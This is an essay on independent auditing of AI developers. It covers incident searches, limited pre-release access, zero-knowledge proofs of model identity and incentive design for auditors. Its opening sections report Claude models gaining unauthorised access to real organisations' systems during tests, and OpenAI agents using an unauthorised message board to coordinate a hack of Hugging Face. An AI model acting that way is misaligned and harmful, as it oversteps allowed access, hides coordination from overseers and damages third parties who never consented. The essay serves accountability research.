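A company preparing for an outside evaluator can find problems before the evaluator has read anything. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

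Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent's search. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. When it scanned them, it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

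Anthropic found the fourth incident itself and might have done so later without METR, but the request gave it a reason to go through its records again, and it then reported the result. Anthropic's July statement was wrong because the scan left out part of the evidence, so an outsider who rechecked the same 141,000 transcripts would also have missed the fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

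Finding four out of four is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, and all of them came from tests built by the same outside partner, so other kinds of incidents might be harder to spot. Readers are also likely to want an independent check when a company uses its own model to look for that model's misconduct. An outside evaluator could provide one by planting fake incidents among the records. If it planted 60 and the search found them all, the search would probably miss fewer than 5% of incidents like those.

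### Testing before release

Most outside testing before a release is much shallower than METR's work at Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and could read its reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. An audit on those terms would reach AAL-1 at most.

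OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have also varied. Its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which would have been too little time for METR to measure a time horizon.

OpenAI gave outsiders a closer look after its agents used an unauthorised message board in July 2026 to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face over several days. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the post. But it decided how long they could stay and could redact what they wrote, so critics had some reason to question the word "independent". Six days is also a short time to reconstruct the behaviour of many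 agents. Without the visit, though, the public would have had only the company's own account of an embarrassing incident.

Government institutes also test models before release. In August 2024 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it and its British counterpart, AISI, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They compared each model with earlier ones on biology, hacking and software tasks.

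Government testers are publicly funded, so they depend less on the companies' goodwill than nonprofits do. They can also use classified knowledge that company staff lack. However, they can't always test the product that customers will get, as AISI found with GPT-5.5's revised safeguards, so even an accurate pre-launch evaluation may not describe the released version.

### When outside tests cause harm

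Outside testers can also do damage. On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed the test in which Claude Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, which was then its standard practice for cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says AISI has since stopped doing so. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its own records, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. All the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is usual when testers want to measure hacking skill.

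These incidents complicate the argument for giving evaluators deeper access. Testers need a model without safeguards to measure the most it can do, and they want realistic conditions. The organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to any of this. A government institute and a specialist contractor each failed to contain a test, so neither official status nor expertise is enough to ensure containment.

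Brundage and colleagues recommend secure testing environments to protect the company's secrets and to keep the company from interfering with the test. After August, these environments clearly also need to protect outsiders. Before each run, testers should at least confirm that a supposedly closed network is closed, and someone who can stop the model should watch the run.

Cutting off the internet makes a test easier for the model to recognise. This is usually acceptable in tests of hacking skill, since the tester mainly wants to know what the model can do. The results of tests of whether a model would choose to attack depend much more on what the model believes. Evaluators can run some of those tests by replaying records of real incidents with simulated tools, as AISI did with Mythos 5.

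## Can a developer prove a result without revealing its model?

Llama 4 Maverick was free to download, so LMArena could show that Meta had advertised it with another version's rating. Most leading developers instead sell access over the internet and keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on their own computers. Their customers can't compare the model that earned a score with the one that answers them. These developers won't hand over the weights for checking, because anyone who has them can run the model without paying and remove its safeguards.

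Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a risk to customers, that a routing service will secretly substitute another model to save money. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the same researchers also raise the possibility of a developer using a costlier model to inflate its results. The second kind of substitution is the greater worry for test scores. Combining a cryptographic commitment with a proof can expose both kinds without disclosing the weights.

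### Committing to a model

A commitment fixes a piece of information without revealing it. The simplest kind uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. With a good hash function, finding two files that share a 256-bit fingerprint would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

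The developer publishes

C = H(W, r),

where H is the hash function, W is the weights and r is a secret random number. It can't later pretend that C belonged to other weights, because it would have to find a second file with the same fingerprint.

The random number matters most when the secret has few possible values. If a developer commits to a score out of 500 without a random number, anyone can find the score by hashing all 501 possible scores and seeing which hash matches.

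A developer that has committed to one model by publishing its fingerprint could still answer questions with another, so each answer needs a proof that it came from the committed model.

### Proving an answer

A language model produces text by arithmetic, most of which consists of multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Repeating all of it would be a complete check, but there is a much cheaper one. Suppose a developer claims that

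| First matrix | Second matrix | Claimed product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 51 |

The last number in the claimed product should be 50. A checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and multiplies each row of the second matrix by them: 5×3 + 6×2 = 27 and 7×3 + 8×2 = 37. Multiplying the first matrix by those results gives 101 and 229. Multiplying the claimed product by 3 and 2 gives 101 and 231. The second numbers differ, so the claim is false.

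For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a billion steps, while this check takes three million. The check misses an error only if the random numbers cancel it out, which is extremely unlikely when they come from a large enough range.

In this example the checker sees both matrices. To keep the weights hidden, the developer first commits to all the numbers in the calculation, so that it can't change them later. It then hashes those commitments to get the random numbers, so no checker has to be present and anyone can verify the finished proof. It also masks the values the proof reveals with more random numbers, so that they would look the same whatever the weights were. Cryptographers call the result a zero-knowledge proof, because it convinces the checker that a statement is true without disclosing anything else.

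### One question from start to finish

Take a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C.

1. Before the test, the developer publishes the fingerprint of its weights.
2. The tester sends the question and the model answers "C". The developer keeps a record of the calculation.
3. From the weights and the record, the developer generates a proof that the committed model, given this question, ranked "C" above every other possible next token.
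4. The tester runs a checking program on the fingerprint, the question, the answer and the proof. If the developer had used another model, or had changed a "B" to a "C" afterwards, the program would reject the proof.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) extended this to whole benchmarks. The developer proves that its model gave each answer and publishes the proofs together, so anyone can check them and add up the score. On their own, these proofs show only that a model with that score exists. To find out whether it is the model on sale, a customer can ask for a proof of an answer to their own question and check that its model fingerprint matches the one in the published proofs.

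South and colleagues worked with small models, including a miniature language model that answered a sample of programming problems. Their bundles also expose every answer, which a rival could use to train a copy. A developer can avoid this by proving only the total score, but then readers can't look for patterns in the mistakes. A face-recognition system with a high overall score might do much worse on some groups of people, and the total would not show it.

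### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic and researchers from universities including EPFL and MIT released FlashProve, a prototype that makes such proofs for a model of commercial size. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 processor proved about 110 tokens a second. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

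孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, compares these results with those of VerInf, an earlier system that had also proved answers from Maverick:

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine | One H100, a data-centre processor |
| Time to prove about 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds, or about 9 seconds in a batch of 24 |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 GB | About 19 MB |
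| Time to check it | 17.7 hours | 17 seconds |

Better hardware explains part of the gain in speed, but not the much smaller proof. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were thousands of times slower than running a model normally. FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times the processor time. According to Sun's account, that ratio is relative to the time a model takes to read a text. Writing is slower than reading, so the ratio may be lower for long answers.

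FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, 2026), or roughly 750 words for the question and answer together. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, but not for a modern model's reasoning on a hard one or an agent's work on a programming task. The limit may not last. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that in August the start-up Attestable announced a system with a 16,000-token window, although the company labelled its results alpha.

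The second limit is that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while developers normally run models with floating-point numbers, which the processor rounds at every step. The two versions nearly always agree, but when two possible tokens are almost tied, the versions may produce different ones, and then an honest developer can't prove the answer its customer received. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) considers this a more fundamental problem than cost.

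Song's own system checks the floating-point calculation directly and allows a margin for rounding. To save time, it examines only a random sample of the work. If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − σ)ᵏ. By default, the system takes 105 samples from each of three groups and accepts a response if less than half of the work in each is wrong. Tightening the tolerance to 10% requires 691 samples from each group and about 6.6 times the resources per proof.

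Song designed these checks to catch providers that cut costs, and they suit that purpose, but they are a poor fit for test scores. A developer could run the right model and then change only the final letter of its answer, and the sample would probably miss the change. FlashProve's stricter check of each output token would catch it.

FlashProve has other weaknesses as a product. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match. The proofs also don't hide the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from the METR team inside the company. Сизов writes that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system.

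### The cost of proving a 500-question test

Proving time depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing proof system, puts FlashProve's cost at 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per active parameter and token. That gives a rough formula:

processor time ≈ 0.56 × 10⁻¹² seconds × active parameters × tokens.

The table applies it to a 500-question test with one attempt per question. It assumes that an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent and that proving time rises in proportion to the length of the text. The larger model has 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models.

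| Active parameters | Tokens per question | H100 time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion | 1,024 | 81 minutes | $4 |
| 17 billion | 20,000 | 26 hours | $80 |
| 450 billion | 20,000 | 700 hours | $2,100 |
| 450 billion | 10 million | 350,000 hours | $1 million |

FlashProve can handle only the case in the first row today. That row's figure is close to the 78 minutes that 21 batches would take at the measured 223 seconds each. The figures in the other rows are probably too low, because a model does more computation per token as the text gets longer. Making several attempts at each question would multiply every figure by the number of attempts.

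The 500 proofs in the first row would fill about 9.4 GB. Checking them one after another at 17 seconds each would take nearly two and a half hours. But a single processor thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so a 24-thread machine that checked 24 at once might finish in under ten minutes.

For a short test, the overhead of 70 to 95 times hardly matters, and neither does the delay, since nobody is waiting for the answers. The same overhead would be far too expensive for a company that wanted to prove every reply to its customers. South and colleagues suggest that customers instead demand proofs of randomly chosen replies. If a service secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, customers who checked 59 replies this way would have a 95% chance of catching it. With an overhead of 80 times, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 8% to the service's processor time.

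### Trusted hardware

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the benchmark inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The tester and the developer agree on a testing program. The hardware takes fingerprints of the program and the weights as they load, then signs a report with a key built into the hardware by its manufacturer. A tester who checks the signature knows which program and weights produced the score.

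Testing a model in a sealed environment takes far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, because the model only has to run. Unlike FlashProve, it can also hide the questions from the developer. A custodian of hidden tasks could load them into the environment and get back only the score.

In exchange, the tester has to trust the hardware's maker. According to Song, this means trusting the maker's secret keys, its firmware, and the hardware's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. *Attestable Audits* also acknowledges this dependence. The risk is greater here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the party with a motive to cheat may own the machine and be able to open it. Song adds that the approach works only on certain processors, not including Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium.

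### Statistical tests of identity

A customer can also check for substitution without the developer's help. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a two-sample test in which the tester sends the same requests many times to a reference copy of the model and to the service, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. If the difference is larger than 95% of the differences that chance alone would produce, the tester concludes that the service is not behaving like the reference.

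*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this test on three unofficial resellers of AI models. At one of them, the answers from supposed copies of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. A service identical to the official one would fail each test by chance 5% of the time and, if the results were independent, would fail both once in 400 times. Hidden instructions or other settings could also cause the difference, so failing doesn't prove that the reseller used another model.

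Passing the test proves even less, as *Real Money, Fake Models* acknowledges, because the test covers only the sampled answers. Small amounts of substitution are especially hard to detect. Suppose the real model answers "yes" to a certain request 50% of the time and a cheaper model does so 30% of the time. If the service has replaced the model completely, a tester who collects about 90 answers each from the service and the real model has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the service uses the cheaper model for only a tenth of requests, its rate of "yes" answers drops from 50% to 48%, and the tester needs about 9,800 answers from each for the same chance.

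The method also needs a trustworthy reference. A tester can run their own copy of a downloadable model, but for a closed model the only reference is the developer's own interface. By comparing against that interface, the tester can catch a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer. An evaluator who tests a model before release could partly solve this by saving several thousand of its answers and comparing them with the product's answers later.

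| Method | What the checker must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | The cryptography and the checking program | 70 to 95 times the processor time |
| Trusted hardware (*Attestable Audits*) | The maker's keys, firmware and protection against tampering | Suitable processors and a testing program that both sides accept |
| Statistical test (*Model Equality Testing*) | The source of the reference answers | Hundreds or thousands of requests |

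Evaluators with access like METR's at Anthropic may not need any of these methods. They could fingerprint the weights used in a test and the weights on the servers that answer customers, then check whether the fingerprints match. This takes little computing, but outsiders have to trust the evaluator, and the evaluator has to know that the company has pointed it to the right servers.

### Where a proof stops

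A proof is strongest on identity, one of the four checks on a reported figure. But the system that earns a score usually includes more than the model's weights. In a hacking test, for example, an agent reads the output of its tools, and FlashProve treats that output as part of the question, so the proof would be just as valid if the developer had typed in a report that an attack had worked. If another model grades the answers, the developer also has to commit to that model and prove its grades.

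A proof also covers only one run and doesn't show that another would give the same answer. Products usually choose among likely tokens at random, so a developer could run a question several times and prove only the best attempt. A model that is right half the time has an 87.5% chance of giving at least one correct answer in three attempts, and the proof of that answer would be valid. FlashProve's main test avoids this problem by requiring the model's top-ranked token, which removes the randomness. Song explicitly leaves the problem out of scope. A tester could prevent it by supplying the random numbers after the developer has committed to the model, so that each question has only one provable answer.

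A proof mostly can't establish validity, since a memorised answer is as easy to prove as one the model worked out. Commitments can help show that the model wasn't trained on the test questions. If the developer publishes the fingerprint on 1 March and the tester writes the questions in April, the questions can't have been in the training data. The model might still find the answers online during the test if it has internet access.

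A proof also cannot show that the developer tried hard to get a high score. 孙 reports that Anthropic suggests a company could prove a negative result, for example that a model spent at least a million tokens examining a software change and found no flaw. FlashProve could generate the proofs in about two and a half hours. But the model would have to work in nearly a thousand separate pieces of 1,024 tokens, which is poorly suited to finding a flaw that spans several files. Even without that limit, finding no flaw in a million tokens of work under poor instructions would be weak evidence that the software is safe.

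### Committing to the test plan

Proofs help least in checking completeness, meaning whether a developer has reported all its results. A developer that tests ten versions and publishes only the best score can still give a valid proof of that score. To make selective reporting visible, the developer also has to commit to its test plan.

Before the first run, the developer would write down the full test set-up, the number of runs and any score that would trigger safeguards. It would then compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, of this plan and register it with an outside body, which would record the date. The developer would publish the plan along with the results, and readers would check that the plan's hash matched the registered one.

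The developer would also log every run, including those that crash. Each entry has a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Changing or deleting the fourth entry changes its fingerprint, h₄, and every later one. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the outside body each evening, it can't rewrite a past day's entries without being caught. A reader who sees ten runs in the plan and seven in the results can ask about the other three.

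If plans are hidden, a developer could register ten different ones and reveal only the one whose test turned out well. To prevent this, the outside body has to publish how many plans each developer has registered and require the developer to reveal all of them by a fixed date, including those for tests it abandoned.

Hashing a plan or a log entry takes a fraction of a second, which is negligible compared with the time needed for a proof. A developer could start doing this now with models of any size and tests of any length. It would have to give up some secrecy, because rivals could learn what it was working on even from a list of abandoned tests.

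Runs that never enter the log are a harder problem. A developer could try a benchmark privately, find the settings that give the score it wants and only then register a plan. The tester can make these private runs less useful by drawing the questions at random from a large hidden pool after registration. This doesn't rule them out, and neither does FlashProve, whose proofs show that a calculation took place but not that the developer did nothing else with its processors. Catching an unlogged run still requires the developer's records of computing use.

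## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditors?

Auditors need access to a developer's computing records, and so far developers have mostly decided who gets it. This creates a conflict of interest, because if an auditor reports bad news, the company can hire a friendlier firm next year or stop giving the auditor access.

The strength of the temptation depends on four quantities. V is the value to the auditor of its future work with the company, and q is how much an honest bad report raises the chance of losing that work. P is what the auditor loses if someone catches it in a false report, and d is the chance of that happening. An auditor that cares only about money will shade its report when

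q × V > d × P.

Suppose the future work is worth $1 million and an honest bad report adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing it. Honesty then costs the auditor $300,000 on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of detection and a penalty of $2 million, lying costs only $100,000 on average. Raising the chance of detection to 20% raises that cost to $400,000, which makes honesty the cheaper choice. Most auditors care about more than money, but there is good evidence that money matters a great deal.

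### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reporting, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the plants and the auditors all thought the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

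Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants used the new system while the other 240 stayed under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

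Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. The table shows the results for airborne particles from boilers. "Just below" means 75% to 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but repeat checks found that 59% did. Many auditors had evidently made up figures that were low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

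Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new system than at those in the old one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The size of this effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group contributed a lot to it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

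The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, and they were the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases with readings up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases with readings over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who faces no checks can take higher pay without reporting more accurately, and one who is checked but still needs the plant's repeat business has a reason to be lenient. They put the cost at about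 $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300.

The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* adds that the new rules ended negotiation over fees.

### What carries over to AI

The result from firms that worked under both systems is the most useful for AI. It suggests that how an evaluator is hired and checked can matter more than whether its staff are honest. Every auditor in the old system was certified, so certifying AI evaluators may not be enough to make their reports reliable.

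The repeat checks are harder to copy for AI because a model's score depends on the harness and token budget. Emissions have an agreed measure, so two teams that sample the same chimney in the same week should get similar readings. For a benchmark, a regulator could fix the whole set-up in advance and pay evaluators according to how closely a second team reproduced their scores.

That wouldn't work for a risk report that rates a danger "low". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when it comes to the risk of losing control of AI. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or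 refute. A second team could still judge the same evidence, but if evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with that team, they would have a reason to guess its answer and keep unusual worries to themselves.

There are also far fewer AI developers than polluting plants. With six developers and one audit each per year, repeating 20% of audits would mean about one repeat a year. Repeating part of every audit would make more sense.

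The plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. An honest report on an AI developer may change little if nobody who reads it can act on it.

### Accountants and rating agencies

Financial auditing has the same conflict, and its best-known failure was at the American energy company Enron. Enron's auditors ignored dubious accounting, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues recall in *Making environmental audits honest*. In 2002, the year after the scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit.

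The PCAOB raises the chance of detection and the penalty in the formula. It doesn't change who hires the auditor, so an auditor can still lose a client by reporting honestly. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but the act didn't require it.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to poor investments that their clients were selling. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link such errors to business pressure. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that rated them for clients. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that charges the companies it rates with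 one that charges investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront, which makes it harder for a client to pay only for a rating it likes. AI developers could accept similar terms without a law, by paying an evaluator in advance or promising it two years of access that they couldn't end early. The evaluator would still want the contract renewed, but it would have less to lose from any one report.

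### The dispute over METR

METR is central to the argument about the independence of AI evaluators because Amodei named it as an example when proposing that developers embed outside evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes unequivocally that it is not.

Gyges starts with METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that the free tokens METR accepts from developers are worth a lot of money.

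The complaint about METR's funding concerns indirect ties to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. Gyges writes that its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split off from, and METR recently received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof.

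Under its published rules, METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its many donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, so it doesn't appear to depend on any single source. It also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. But its stated donation rule doesn't mention investors, so it wouldn't obviously exclude a charity whose donors hold shares in Anthropic.

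The free tokens that developers give METR are less of a problem than they sound. METR uses them for its tests, other research and engineering, and buying them would spend donors' money without telling it any more about the models. But METR depends on developers for the tokens, and a developer could cut them off. Requiring developers to supply tokens to every qualified evaluator would remove that threat.

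METR also doesn't need to match Anthropic's staff numbers, since auditors normally check samples. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. A bank can't dismiss a government examiner, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. METR can publish what it finds, but it can't make Anthropic change anything.

Gyges goes further and accuses Amodei of using the comparison with bank supervision to sabotage real regulation, and METR of complicity for not correcting it. The essay's evidence shows that the arrangement is weak, but it falls far short of showing bad faith. METR has also been modest about its role before, saying in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability" through its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. Its embedded work goes much deeper, so it would be useful for METR to say which of these, if either, it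 now provides.

### The charities behind the evaluators

Joe Bak-Coleman makes a broader complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of its members grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they will do the most good and has funded a great deal of work on catastrophic risks from AI. According to Bak-Coleman, the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that set up the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, had earlier worked for OpenAI and for an effective altruism funder. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel about an environmental inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell.

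These ties could bias an evaluator in either direction. Donors with shares in Anthropic might prefer reassuring reports, while donors who fear a catastrophe, and staff who joined the field because they share that fear, might prefer alarming ones. These pressures won't necessarily cancel out, and they may also affect which dangers evaluators study. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn of "industry and ideological capture" and say that plans for outside verification concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and give little attention to everyday harms.

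METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is some evidence that these ties have not made it lenient, but it isn't conclusive, because readers also need to trust reports whose evidence they aren't allowed to see. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less if they knew all the details, and METR currently applies that test to itself. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would be worth doing, although METR would choose and pay the firm.

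Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's written standard for independence. Its checklist covers whether evaluators work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they used to or are about to. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, but the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman knew of the talks only because METR disclosed more than the standard required. METR's report on four developers, including OpenAI, credited Tom Cunningham, who had recently left OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention his job there.

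Other fields have simple rules for competing interests. The scientific journal PNAS treats those from the previous 48 months as relevant. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology also count ties to a competitor of the company whose product is under discussion. Someone with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose shares held in them by a competitor of the developer they evaluate, but it doesn't forbid that competitor from controlling them. For example, Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a critical report by Goodfire on OpenAI would be easier to believe without that investment.

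### Who should pay?

METR avoids fees by relying on donors, an approach that would be hard to copy across an industry. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) instead argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, under a conflict-of-interest policy. This position is reasonable because unpaid work limits the field to organisations with generous donors, but Apollo is itself an evaluator and has a financial interest in the argument.

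Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend on one evaluation fee, but it could hope to sell Anthropic other services, a conflict of interest that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts for accountants.

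Many of those who recommend more audits would also benefit from them, so they are not neutral judges of how much auditing is needed, though their proposals may be right. Staff from METR, Apollo and the safety-testing company UL Solutions contributed to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Kalkar and three colleagues, all from the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, want verification to cover companies that only use AI as well as those that develop it.

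With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would spend it. At $1 million each, a low estimate for an AAL-2 audit, six audits would cost $6 million. If developers contributed in proportion to revenue, a developer with 40% of their combined revenue would pay $2.4 million whatever its audit found. The main difficulty is deciding who controls the fund. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can stop paying, and if developers sit on the board, they can jointly favour lenient evaluators, just as each could when choosing its own. A compulsory levy with an independent board would avoid both problems, but it would need a law.

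### Who should choose?

A central fund would do much less good if each developer still picked its own auditor. If a regulator assigned them instead, auditors would gain little by being lenient, even if only two firms were qualified, because neither could win work by pleasing the developer. But the assigned firm might need time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor has to learn a client's business. A term of two or three years might suit AI, followed by a new team so that the auditors don't grow too close to the company.

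Several American states have favoured licensing verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues describe an independent verification organisation as a licensed expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. They think its findings should apply only to a particular version and use of the system, so that a developer can't treat one favourable finding as approval of everything it sells. In September 2026, California passed the first state framework for designating such bodies on the basis of their expertise, independence and documented methods.

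Licensing can keep out incompetent firms, but it does little to prevent leniency if developers choose among the licensed firms, since the most lenient firm may get the most work. Gujarat's old system had the same weakness. Licensing would work better if a regulator assigned auditors from the list of licensed firms.

### Who should check the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers of certificate and specialist endorsements. This would help buyers and governments distinguish a firm that can test for biological risks from one that can only review documents. But established evaluators would probably write the requirements, and they would have to do so while the methods are still unsettled. They could define competence as what they already do, which would shut out newcomers with better methods.

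They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need final government approval, and it could revoke accreditation. It could also read an evaluator's working papers, look for pressure from the developer and repeat some tests. I expect its main weakness would be technical.

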